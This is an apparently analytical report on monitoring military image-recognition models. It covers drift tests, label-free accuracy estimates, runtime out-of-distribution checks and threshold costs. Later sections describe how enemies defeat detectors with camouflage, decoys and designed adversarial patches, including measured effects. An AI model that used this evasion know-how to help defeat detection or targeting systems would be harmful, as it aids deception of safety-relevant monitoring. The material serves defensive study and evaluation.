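The published tests used no military data. On a US survey of medical spending, Prinster and colleagues introduced a harmless shift after 500 of 3,000 cases. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not. On small photographs with artificially altered brightness, the weighted version raised no alarm for mild changes but did for the most severe. When they changed the relationship between inputs and answers in the medical data, the weighted version needed an average of 116 labelled cases to detect the change, compared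 with 537 for an earlier method with similar control of false alarms. At ten verified cases a week, collecting 116 would still take nearly 12 weeks.

Video is another difficulty. Prinster and colleagues corrected their theory to add the condition that each new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. Video breaks this condition because each frame resembles the one just before it. Using one image per vehicle or per flight should reduce the problem.

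### Estimating accuracy without labels

A commander would rather know that accuracy has fallen from 84% to 69% than that MMD² has risen to 0.20. The most transparent way to estimate accuracy is importance weighting, which reweights old test results to match the current mix of conditions. Suppose a model was 90% accurate in desert and 60% in woodland, and 80% of the test images showed desert and the rest woodland. Its overall accuracy was 84%. If 70% of the current images show woodland and the rest desert, the estimate becomes 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60%, or 69%. As *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, this and most similar methods assume that P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input, has not changed. The calculation also needs earlier test results from woodland.

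Other methods use the model's confidence. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of its answers with a confidence of 0.80 are right, so its average confidence is an estimate of its accuracy. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), introduced in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, needs less from the scores. It chooses a threshold t on labelled test data so that:

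share of test cases with a score below t = error rate on the test data

The estimated error rate in the field is the share of new cases that score below t. For example, if a model got 10% of its test images wrong and 10% of all its test images scored below 0.62, t is 0.62. If 25% of this month's images score below 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

Garg and colleagues adjusted the model's scores on the original data, then tested ATC on a set of satellite images. Its estimates were off by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 12.8 for average confidence. ATC did worse on everyday photographs that included new subtypes of familiar categories, with an average error of about 7 to 20 points, depending on the dataset and version. The military equivalent would be using a tank detector on images of a new type of tank.

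Confidence-based methods fail badly when a model becomes confidently wrong. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, showed this with recordings that China's Naval Aviation University made from a coastal radar at Yantai. The recordings cover less than three days in November 2022, but the sea ranged from fairly calm to rough. They contain real echoes from cargo ships and steel buoys, as well as a simulated target. The researchers trained eight detectors, each on data from a single recording of about 65 seconds, and tested each detector on the other 70 recordings. They then compared the true error rates with several label-free estimates:

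| Method | Average error, target or no target | Average error, five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 points | 38.3 points |
| ATC, using maximum confidence | 27.1 points | 31.8 points |
| Optimal transport | 3.8 points | 9.5 points |
| Optimal transport with a threshold | 2.2 points | 6.2 points |

These averages give equal weight to each band of true error rates, so cases where a detector did very badly count as much as the more common cases where it did well. This means they aren't directly comparable with Garg's figures. Average confidence and ATC were least accurate when the detectors performed worst, and they usually overestimated the detectors' performance. A team that used them to schedule retraining would have been wrongly reassured when the detectors most needed it.

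Optimal transport did better because it compares the model's outputs with the mix of classes in the training data. Suppose half the training cases contained targets. In rough seas, the detector reports a target in 90% of cases and is 99% confident in every answer. Average confidence gives an estimated error rate of 1%. But if only half the cases contain targets, at least 40% of the answers must be wrong. Optimal transport finds the smallest total change to the model's probabilities that would make them match a half-and-half mix, which gives an estimate of 40.2%.

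This works only if the mix of classes has stayed the same. If a fleet has arrived and 90% of the cases now contain targets, the method would report an error rate of 40% even if the detector were almost perfect. The assumption is reasonable for a fixed radar tracking the same buoys for three days, but poor in a war, where an enemy can bring in or withdraw most of its launchers in a week.

### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

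Without assumptions about the shift, a change in P(Y|X) cannot be detected from unlabelled data. Suppose a model labels 1,000 canvas-covered trucks "civilian", but an enemy has converted some of them into rocket launchers. The model's accuracy on these trucks is 98% if 20 of them hide rockets and 70% if 300 do. If the pictures are identical in both cases, the model gives the same outputs with the same confidence, so no statistic calculated from the pictures and outputs can distinguish the two cases.

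Garg and colleagues proved more generally that even someone with perfect knowledge of the original labelled data and the new inputs can work out an arbitrary model's new accuracy only if their assumptions about the shift leave just one possible P(Y|X). Therefore, no single method works for every kind of shift.

The choice of assumption can even decide whether accuracy seems to have risen or fallen. Suppose a simple model calls every long vehicle a launcher and every short one a lorry. In testing, half the vehicles were launchers, 90% of launchers looked long, and 30% of lorries did too. The model was right 80% of the time, and 60% of the vehicles looked long. In the field, only 36% look long:

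| Assumption | What has stayed the same | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The chance that a long or short vehicle is a launcher | 83% |
| Label shift | The chance that a launcher or lorry looks long | 72% |

Both explanations fit the unlabelled data perfectly. Under the second, launchers now make up only 10% of the vehicles. An intelligence report that most of the launchers have left would support the lower figure, as would a small labelled sample. More unlabelled images would not help decide between the two explanations.

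### Harmless shifts and alarm fatigue

In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) reviewed 94 studies of monitoring, much of it in commercial systems. They report that some input shifts are harmless, some failures cause no detectable shift, and two-sample tests such as KS raise too many alerts when the software has no definition of normal variation. Engineers who receive many pointless alerts may stop investigating them, a problem known as alert fatigue.

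The size of a shift is a poor predictor of how much it harms performance. In Almansour and Tonguz's experiment, the same move to unfamiliar images lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by almost 14 points but lowered that of a larger model, ViT-B/16, by only about 7. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) found strong asymmetries when detectors trained on one infrared dataset were tested on another. KS and MMD give the same distance in both directions, so the distance alone cannot predict a loss that depends on direction. Even the best detector in that study missed over 40% of the drones, and it missed more against cluttered city backgrounds and when a drone was about as warm as its surroundings.

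*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as one that raises the model's expected loss too far above its normal level. Without labels, a monitor has to look for indirect signs of this increase.

One sign of drift is disagreement between models. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a method that trains a model whose last layer can generate many slightly different versions of its answers. D3M finds the version that disagrees most often with the main model on a batch of new data. It raises an alarm if this disagreement exceeds the level seen in, say, 90% of ordinary batches, which sets the false-alarm rate at about 10%.

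The evidence for D3M is mostly medical. When tissue images came from a different hospital, D3M detected the harmful shift in 89% of trials with only 10 images and 99% with 50, compared with 42% and 69% for a version of MMD. On a small heart-disease dataset, its results varied greatly between runs, and another test did better with 50 cases. The performance of a model trained on earlier hospital records barely changed on records from 2018 onwards, and D3M raised few alarms on these compared with other methods. But different versions of a model can make the same mistake. Zang and colleagues warn of this for pairs of radar detectors trained on the same data, and the danger is probably at least as great for versions that share everything except the last layer.

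Another approach is to raise an alarm only when a detector finds both a shift in the data and a drop in the model's confidence. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested this on models for tabular data, such as credit and hospital records. The share of harmless shifts that the detector correctly ignored rose from 50% to 83%, while the share of harmful shifts that it detected fell only from 80% to 77%.

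Suppose 20 harmless shifts and 2 harmful ones occur in a month. At those rates, the single test would raise about 12 alarms, 14% of them for harmful shifts, while the double test would raise about 5, 31% of them for harmful shifts. That is a good tradeoff if the rates hold, but an overconfident model would show no drop in confidence, so the double test would suppress true alarms. The radar detectors at Yantai behaved this way, so a unit using similar models should not require a drop in confidence for every alarm.

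### Grouping by place, season and sensor

Many confusing alarms come from pooling data that a team should chart separately. Suppose a model's mean confidence is 0.85 over desert and 0.65 over woodland. If three quarters of the images show desert, the overall mean is 0.80. If the unit moves and three quarters now show woodland, the overall mean falls to 0.70, and the CUSUM chart in the earlier example raises an alarm on day four, although nothing has changed within either terrain. Separate charts for each terrain would not raise an alarm. The move still matters because the model may well be less accurate over woodland, but the unit can look up the woodland results from testing instead of searching for a fault.

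Pooling can also hide a real fault. If a scratched lens lowers mean confidence by 0.10 on one of ten aircraft, the fleet average falls by only 0.01. That is within the allowance of 0.02, so the fleet's chart may never raise an alarm. A chart for that aircraft alone would raise one on the fourth day.

The reference sample should come from the same season as the data being checked. Comparing July with January will almost certainly trigger an alarm because of the leaves and longer days, and comparing it with the previous July removes these ordinary effects. A unit in its first year at a site has no data from the previous July. It could borrow data from a similar site, but the alarms would then be harder to interpret.

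Grouping data by five terrains, four seasons and ten sensors makes 200 combinations, many with very little data. Even if each group's chart raised only one false alarm a year, 200 charts would together raise one roughly every two days. It is better to create a group only where a problem would lead to a different response, such as repairing one camera or restricting the model's use in woodland, and to set higher alarm levels when there are many charts.

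Records of other changes can explain many of the remaining alarms. Leest and colleagues give the example of a sudden drop in young visitors to a shopping website. The cause could be an advertising campaign aimed at older people, a rival's sale or a fault in the data feed, and each calls for a different response. They found that chat messages and personal notes often hold the knowledge companies need to distinguish such causes. A military team could instead log redeployments, camera replacements and software updates on the same timeline as its charts. If an alarm has no obvious explanation, the team can use its limited labels on a random sample from the affected group, including images in which the model found nothing.

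## Checking each input on the platform

Drift tests compare batches of images, but the software on a drone has to determine immediately whether to label an object. Runtime out-of-distribution (OOD) detection runs on the platform and scores how unusual each input is, or how unusual the model's response to it is. If the score passes a threshold, the software withholds the model's output or sends it to a person. If fog covers the lens, for example, the crew might see "image unreliable" instead of a confident "lorry".

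One reason to check each input on the platform is that testers can't try everything beforehand. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can alter the output.

### Where the checks sit

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, run three checks in series on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

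1. An operating-domain check compares the aircraft's position and attitude with limits that the designers set, such as a roll of no more than 10 degrees.
2. An input check measures four properties of the image, including brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of them is extreme by the standards of the training data.
3. A model check compares numbers inside the detector, just before its output, with the ranges recorded during correct detections.

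The first two checks run before the model does, so a rejected image uses no further computing. The checks also miss different problems. When Dario and colleagues added artificial fog, blur and noise to their test images, the recorded position of the aircraft stayed the same, so the first check could not detect the change. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes another failure, in which an image looks normal and the model gives a confident answer without the internal features it normally relies on. Guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, lists the model's internal representation of the situation as a monitoring target, alongside its inputs and outputs.

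A military operating-domain check could compare altitude, zoom and viewing angle with the ranges covered in testing. It would need almost no computing. Viewing angle alone can greatly affect accuracy. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks to recognise 40 types of civilian vehicle in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which a moving radar builds from its echoes. Networks trained at one angle scored 83–89% at that angle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. The viewing angle is always available on the platform, so Shaya suggests deferring to an analyst when it is far from any training angle.

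### Four kinds of score and what they cost

Most research has gone into scores taken from the model itself. A classifier produces a raw number for each class k, called a logit (z_k), and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of them:

MSP = max over k of [ exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j) ]

A low maximum softmax probability (MSP) is a warning sign that an input may be unlike the training data. Two researchers proposed MSP as a simple baseline in 2016. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found it still competitive with newer scores.

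MSP depends only on the differences between logits, so it ignores their overall level. The energy score uses the level as well:

E = −log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the logits for tank, lorry and car are 9, 4 and 3 for one image, and 5, 0 and −1 for another. MSP is 99% for both. The energy is −9.0 for the first and −5.0 for the second, and the higher energy indicates that the second image is more unusual.

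Distance scores use the model's features, f, from just before the logits. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far f is from the nearest class average, μ_c:

d² = min over c of [ (f − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μ_c) ]

S records how the features vary together in the training data, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where training images vary little. A nearest-neighbour score instead scales each image's feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance from the new image to the k-th closest reference image.

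The last kind of score needs an ensemble, which is a group of separately trained models. With H standing for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, their disagreement is:

H(average of the models' probabilities) − average of H(each model's probabilities)

If one model assigns a 100% probability to a tank and another assigns 100% to a lorry, the disagreement is 1 bit. If both assign 50% to each, the disagreement is zero because their predictions match, both indicating that the image is ambiguous.

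The table gives rough estimates of what these scores add to a model with 10 classes and 25 million weights. It assumes 256 features and 10,000 reference images, as in a radar test for the US Navy and Air Force (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*).

| Score | Extra memory | Extra computing per input |
|---|---|---|
| MSP or energy | Almost none | A few dozen operations |
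| Mahalanobis distance | 0.3 MB | Under 1 million multiplications |
| Nearest neighbour | 10 MB | About 2.6 million multiplications |
| Ensemble of five models | 400 MB | Four more runs of a full model |

A vision model often needs billions of operations per image, so even a small drone that runs one should be able to compute the first three scores. A nearest-neighbour score needs more memory and computation as the reference set grows, and a million images would take about 1 GB. For a detector, the computation also grows in proportion to the number of boxes.

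An ensemble is much harder to fit. If one model takes 30 milliseconds per image and the processor has to run five in turn, the ensemble takes 150 milliseconds. In that time, a munition flying at 250 metres a second would travel 37.5 metres, compared with 7.5 metres for one model. A vehicle with a generator could carry enough processors to run all five at once.

### Setting the threshold

Engineers commonly run the check on familiar images and choose the threshold that accepts 95% of them. Rainey and colleagues chose 99%, so they set the threshold at the 9,900th smallest distance among their 10,000 reference images. This method needs no OOD examples, but it fixes only the false-alarm rate, and only for inputs like the ones used to set it. Rainey's reference images were simulated. On real radar images of the same ten vehicles from similar angles, the thresholds meant to flag 1% of images flagged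 16% to 32%, depending on the model.

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested whether knowing the threat in advance helps. They tried 24 combinations of dataset, network and score on small everyday pictures, against nine threats that included new kinds of object, blur and deliberate attacks. Thresholds worked best when the researchers had tuned them with examples of the threat that followed. Mixing in the eight other threats made them worse. With no knowledge of the threat, the best approach was to use familiar images alone and choose the threshold that maximised:

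√(share of wrong outputs rejected × share of right outputs accepted)

This did better than the 95% rule on measures that balance the two kinds of mistake. A unit expecting smoke could therefore add smoky images to its tuning set, but if it had plenty, it would do better to train the model on them. Unexpected threats are harder to handle, and the published scores of many OOD methods are probably too optimistic for them.

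### Why most flags are false

Even a check that sounds accurate will mostly raise false alarms if OOD inputs are rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is OOD, and the check catches 95% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are OOD, and the check flags 95 of those. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary inputs, so under 2% of its flags are correct.

| Share of inputs that are OOD | OOD inputs caught | False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
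|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40% | 5% | 40 | 4,995 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 95% | 5% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |

The second row is closer to what researchers have measured on hard cases. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, using thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. Scores based on logits missed more than 60% of OOD images on average. The last row might describe a unit's first days in a new country, when flags are much more informative because so many inputs are unfamiliar.

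The check makes more mistakes than never flagging anything would, 5,000 compared with 100 in the first row. It raises about 53 false flags for each OOD input it catches, so it is worth having only if letting one through does more than 53 times the harm of a false flag. That could easily be true for a munition about to strike, but it is less likely for a search display whose boxes an analyst will examine anyway.

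Requiring three flags in a row would reduce false alarms. If frames were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall from 5% to about 0.01%. But a shadow that triggers a flag in one frame will usually still be there in the next, so the real improvement would be much smaller.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

In the base-rate example, a flag counts as right if the input was OOD, but a commander cares more about whether the output was wrong. A model can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and get a familiar one wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argued that researchers should judge a check by the errors it catches, because the check that best spots unusual inputs may not be the best at spotting mistakes.

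Rainey and colleagues found both in their radar test. They trained 50 copies of a network on simulated SAR images of ten military vehicles, adding heavy random noise to help the networks cope better with real images. They used the nearest-neighbour score to flag images that looked unlike the noisy training data. The table shows two of the four networks they examined in detail. Of the 50, network A was the least accurate and network D the most accurate on the real images used to tune the training.

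| Test images | Network | Flagged | Correct among flagged | Correct among unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without the noise | A | 66% | 98% | 99% |
| Simulated, without the noise | D | 91% | 93% | 96% |
| Real, similar angles | A | 30% | 52% | 76% |
| Real, similar angles | D | 32% | 78% | 92% |
| Real, about 30 degrees elevation | A | 88% | 25% | 36% |
| Real, about 30 degrees elevation | D | 96% | 80% | 100% (5 images) |

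On the clean simulated images, the check would have discarded hundreds of correct answers for very little benefit. At the higher elevation, it flagged nearly everything for both networks, although one was right 26% of the time and the other 81%. Rainey and colleagues reasonably concluded that their OOD score was not a good stand-in for performance. On real images from similar angles, however, flagged answers were clearly more likely to be wrong.

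Shaya's radar experiments show how a gap in the training data can produce a plausible wrong answer. In one, 30 vehicle types had training images at both 15 and 60 degrees, while the other ten had them only at 15. At 60 degrees, the networks identified those ten correctly 9% of the time and mislabeled 89.5% of their images as one of the other 30. Accuracy had been 22% when no type had training images at 60 degrees. The networks had apparently learned that anything seen from that angle must be one of the 30. They scored 69% on those 30 types, so a user could easily have thought they worked well at that angle.

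Shaya describes the result as confident misidentification, but counted only which type the network chose and did not measure its confidence. MSP or energy might have caught some of these errors. The proposed rule about angles would find no gap if it checked only the type the network names, because that type has training images at 60 degrees. If it checked all 40 types, it would find ten gaps and send every image taken at 60 degrees to an analyst.

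Another of Shaya's tests raises a doubt about distance scores. With the vehicle blacked out of every training and test image, a network still identified the vehicle's type from the surrounding ground 63% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. If a model's features partly describe the ground, a large distance may mean only that a known type of vehicle is on ground the model has not seen before.

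Sometimes the unusual input is what the user wants to find. *GEPC* (2026) sets up a radar test in which patches of empty sea count as familiar and patches containing ships count as OOD, so a patrol aircraft that discarded the OOD patches would discard the ships.

### Objects that get no box

Object detectors are harder to check than classifiers. A classifier gives an answer for every image, so the out-of-distribution (OOD) check always has something to score. A detector typically generates about 1,000 candidate boxes, drops those with low confidence and removes duplicates. The OOD check then scores the boxes that are left. If an unfamiliar launcher has no box by that stage, the check never scores it.

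Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, measured how often this happens with everyday photographs. On one OOD set in the standard benchmark, one detector trained on road scenes produced no boxes in 59% of the images. The usual summary figure, AUROC, is the probability that the check scores a random OOD box as more suspicious than a random familiar one, so objects without a box can't lower it.

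Montoya's team then built a cleaner benchmark and counted how many unknown objects each method found. Averaged across detectors, the checks correctly identified about 14% of unknown objects that resembled the training classes, such as a fox for a detector trained on dogs. Among the least similar objects, checks based on the detector's output found about 3%, and checks based on its features found about 9%. The detectors were more likely to draw a box around similar objects, but also more likely to mistake them for something familiar. By analogy, a military detector might label a new type of tank as a known type, and miss a small ground robot entirely.

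Lowering the detector's confidence threshold would give the check more boxes to examine, but more rocks and shadows would be boxed too. Checking the whole frame can catch glare or fog but not a small object. A distant lorry measuring 8 by 4 pixels occupies about 0.0015% of a high-definition frame, so it barely affects the overall brightness.

The choice of detector also limits which scores a team can use. Montoya and colleagues could test only output-based scores on YOLOv8, a popular fast detector, because it has no features tied to individual boxes. A team that wants distance scores on a drone has to consider this when choosing a detector.

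### Limits in theory

Li and colleagues argue that these scores measure the wrong thing. MSP measures how strongly the model favours one of its known classes, and feature distance measures whether the image is unusual in the features the model has learned. A model trained to separate tanks from lorries may learn little besides turrets. A self-propelled gun, which also has a turret, could then look like an ordinary tank.

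Their experiments support this. They trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537 at telling the dogs from the familiar images, where 0.5 is chance. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. Larger models did better, but performance improved slowly with size. Ensembles have a different problem, which is that their models' predictions become more alike as training data grow, even for kinds of object absent from that data.

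Training a model to be unsure about a collection of odd images helps it detect similar ones. But in one of Li's tests, this training also cut accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. For a drone that has to keep recognising lorries through dust, that loss outweighs the better detection.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved limits on any method that learns only from familiar examples. If all we know is that familiar and OOD inputs never overlap, no algorithm can guarantee near-perfect detection in every case, however many familiar examples it collects. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and an input that falls in a gap could be either kind.

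Detection is possible under stronger assumptions, such as that every OOD input lies at least a known distance from all familiar ones. If the familiar inputs also fall within a known range, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples they need. Sensor failures such as a black frame probably satisfy the distance assumption, but a slightly modified tank may not, and an enemy can design inputs to violate it.

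Garov and Chaudhuri also proved a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no fixed number of examples is enough for all situations if the possible situations are varied enough. This is the case when, for arbitrarily large sets of inputs, any division into familiar and OOD could be the true one and the inputs can occur with any frequency. These theorems don't rule out a useful check for a particular sensor and threat, but a supplier who promises to detect anything unfamiliar must be assuming something about what the unfamiliar looks like.

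### What the platform does with a flag

A flag is useful only if the platform can do something better than trust the model. The options have different costs in a fight:

| Response | When it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain from giving a label | Someone else will search the area | A real launcher may go unreported |
| Ask the operator | There is time and a working radio link | Attention, delay and a transmission that an enemy may detect or jam |
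| Switch to another sensor or model | The backup copes with the conditions that caused the flag | Weight, power and memory; turning on a radar can reveal the platform |
| Stop the function | A wrong output could kill the wrong people | A lost target, weapon or defence |

Dario and colleagues score a check by the errors it prevents, the errors that remain and the useful output it discards. In the radar test, Network D made 172 errors on 1,345 real images from similar angles. Abstaining on every flagged image would have prevented 96 of those errors and left 76, but it would also have discarded 336 correct answers. If the software removes the box as well as the label, the analyst will see what looks like an empty field. Showing "unknown object" keeps the warning and gives the analyst something to examine.

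Asking the operator recovers many of those correct answers, but it takes time and isn't possible for a munition in its last two seconds of flight. At one input per second, the 100,000 inputs in the base-rate example would take about 28 hours and produce a flag every 20 seconds. If each flag took ten seconds to judge, the operator would spend half of every shift on flags and find an OOD input about once every 18 minutes. The operator would probably start dismissing flags without looking at them.

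A backup sensor, like a sensor used to verify detections, helps most when it fails in different ways from the main sensor. Switching to another model on the same camera won't help if the lens is dirty. The backup also needs its own testing, including on the cases that cause a switch, since it will be used almost only in those cases.

Runtime assurance is a design in which a monitor hands control from a complex component to a simpler, trusted one. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends it among other methods. The approach works well when there is a safe default, such as a drone flying home or a loitering munition circling until someone decides. For a system defending a ship from missiles, doing nothing may be the most dangerous response, and an unfamiliar missile is the kind of input that could trigger a flag.

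One platform can therefore need several thresholds. A drone might draw a box around a doubtful shape and save the frame for engineers to study, but not send the location to a weapon until a second sensor or a person has confirmed it.

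## When the enemy causes the shift

When an enemy changes the appearance of its forces, the resulting distribution shift differs from natural drift. The snow that troubled Maven's models in Ukraine affected everything in view, but an enemy can disguise its rocket launchers and leave its lorries alone. It will also pick whichever disguise it thinks the model handles worst. Snow looks the same after engineers retrain a model on snowy images, but an enemy can respond to the new model with another disguise.

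### Nets, cages and designed patterns

Ordinary concealment hides a target from both people and machines. Kirichenko (2025), for example, reports that Hezbollah hid missile launch sites under fire-suppression blankets in the 2006 Lebanon war. Nets, branches and smoke work in much the same way. Like new foliage, they cause a covariate shift and mainly reduce recall.

Decoys mainly reduce precision. When an enemy puts out inflatable launchers, some objects that look like launchers no longer are, which is concept drift.

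Crews also improvise changes to their vehicles, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. Russian crews built "turtle tanks" by adding metal shells to protect against drones, and the shells also changed the tanks' outlines. The designs changed so quickly that the next version might already be in service by the time Ukraine had examined a captured tank, according to The Telegraph's *The truth about Russia's turtle tanks*.

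An adversarial pattern is designed against a known type of model. The designer runs software that uses a copy of the model, or a similar one, to search for markings that lower its confidence. The result may look like meaningless blotches to a person. Designing a pattern takes more knowledge than hanging a net, but an enemy could get that knowledge by capturing a drone or guessing which public detector a supplier started from.

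### Evidence from recent wars

The best-known field example is the car tyres Russia laid on the wings of its bombers in 2023. Schuyler Moore of US Central Command said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) treated this as confirmation of Russia's purpose. Moore's colleague Michael Foster was more cautious in DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants ‘self-service’ computer vision for warfighters*, where he called defeating AI the "presumed point" of the tyres. Neither gave an error rate. The missiles Russia probably meant to confuse compare the scene with stored images, which doesn't necessarily involve a trained model.

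*Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes pictures that appeared in late May 2026 of Russian lorries with white stripes or swirls over their usual dark green. Ukraine was using AI-assisted drones against Russian supply routes at the time. A spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's defence innovation platform, said Russia was continuously testing new camouflage while Ukrainian developers adapted, according to Euromaidan Press's *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*.

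It is unclear whether the stripes worked. In Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), one Russian blogger doubted that they would affect modern algorithms, and the researcher Branka Marijan pointed out that paint offers little protection from a thermal camera. None of these reports compares how often drones found striped and plain lorries.

Accounts of decoys and camouflage disagree about whether people or machines are easier to fool. Breaking Defense reported that Ukrainian dummies routinely trick Russian drone operators and that machine vision has proven even easier to deceive. But CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. Both could be right, because a thermal model might detect a warm engine under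 a net and also classify a heated dummy as real.

Before the first large strikes on Iran in 2026, the United States and Israel set out inflatable aircraft and nets to mislead Iranian analysts studying satellite images, according to Ynet's *Not just missiles and jets*. The war also produced false evidence of deception. Islam (2026), in *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base*, found that a widely shared picture of painted decoy jets was AI-generated. A monitoring team that retrained its model to handle painted decoys because of that picture would have wasted its time.

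### Measured effects

Controlled tests give firmer numbers. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector at TNO, a Dutch research institute, on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. They then tested it on 303 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles of seven of those types. Their measure was mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 that combines finding objects, naming them correctly and drawing the box in the right place. They also retrained the detector after using an AI image editor to add camouflage to copies of the training photographs:

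| Test photographs | mAP, original training | mAP, with edited photographs added |
|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| All camouflage | 56.8 | 69.9 |
| Foliage | 54.1 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 60.4 | 74.8 |
| Multi-spectral camouflage | 75.4 | 70.9 |

Camouflage lowered the original detector's score by about 30 points, even though nobody had designed it to defeat that detector. Most of the photographs were close-ups from the ground that showed the vehicle clearly, so the main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart. A drone might also fail to find the vehicles at all. The multi-spectral row, for material meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor, covers only four vehicle types, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other rows.

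Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested designed patterns against a YOLOv3 car detector, assuming the attacker had full knowledge of the model. In digital tests, pasting a designed pattern onto car roofs cut mean average precision (mAP) from 56 to 6. A random pattern of the same size cut it to 20, so covering the roof accounted for 36 of the 50 points lost. Woo and Lee attribute the damage mainly to the design. That explanation fits the mAP figures poorly, though it does fit the detector's confidence, which fell by 73% with the designed pattern and 29% with the random one. An enemy without access to the model may be able to degrade detection enough with a crude change.

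### Range, angle and weather

Designed patterns lose some of their effect outdoors. Woo and Lee report tests with printed patterns on or around three cars, which cameras filmed from about 40 metres up in a side street and 60 metres up over a car park. The table shows how much of the detector's usual confidence remained:

| Place and position of pattern | Share of usual confidence remaining |
|---|---|
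| Side street, on the roof | 20–34% |
| Side street, on the ground around the car | 43% and 75% |
| Car park, on the roof | 21%, 51% and 75% |

In the digital tests, patterns around the car reduced confidence more than patterns on the roof, but outdoors the roof patterns reduced it more. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes in viewpoint spoil a pattern on the ground, while one on the roof moves with the car.

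Whether a pattern hides a car depends on the display threshold. If the detector normally gives a car a confidence of 0.90 and the display threshold is 0.60, a roof pattern in the side street would lower the score to between 0.18 and 0.31, and the car would disappear from the screen. The weakest ground pattern would lower the score only to 0.67, so the car would stay on the screen.

The outdoor tests produced 7,351 video frames but involved only three cars, so they provide far fewer independent cases than frames. Woo and Lee's table of outdoor results also cites a 2022 experiment by Du and colleagues. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) reports that Du's printed patterns lowered detection scores by 25% to 85%, a very similar range. The two sets of results probably come from the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

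Evidence on viewing angle comes largely from simulations and scale models. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used a driving simulator to view a disguised car from all sides, at elevations from 0 to 60 degrees, but its real-world tests used 1:24 scale models. *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (2024) imitated the view from a drone at 30 to 60 metres by photographing a toy car with a 2-centimetre patch on its roof. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) used model aircraft. Scale models reproduce the geometry but leave out haze, vibration and the compression of video sent over a weak radio link.

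Military drones often watch from kilometres away. The roof pattern in the outdoor tests was about 1.2 metres long. From 5 kilometres, with a 2-degree field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide, it would be about 13 pixels long, and most of its fine detail would be lost. Distance should reduce the effect of a net or a changed outline less.

Simulated rain, fog, snow and changes in light weakened the patterns only slightly, with the roof pattern reducing the detector's confidence by 64% instead of 73%. The same conditions lowered the detector's mAP on undisguised cars from 56 to 34, so bad weather may help the enemy more by degrading the detector than it hurts them by weakening the pattern.

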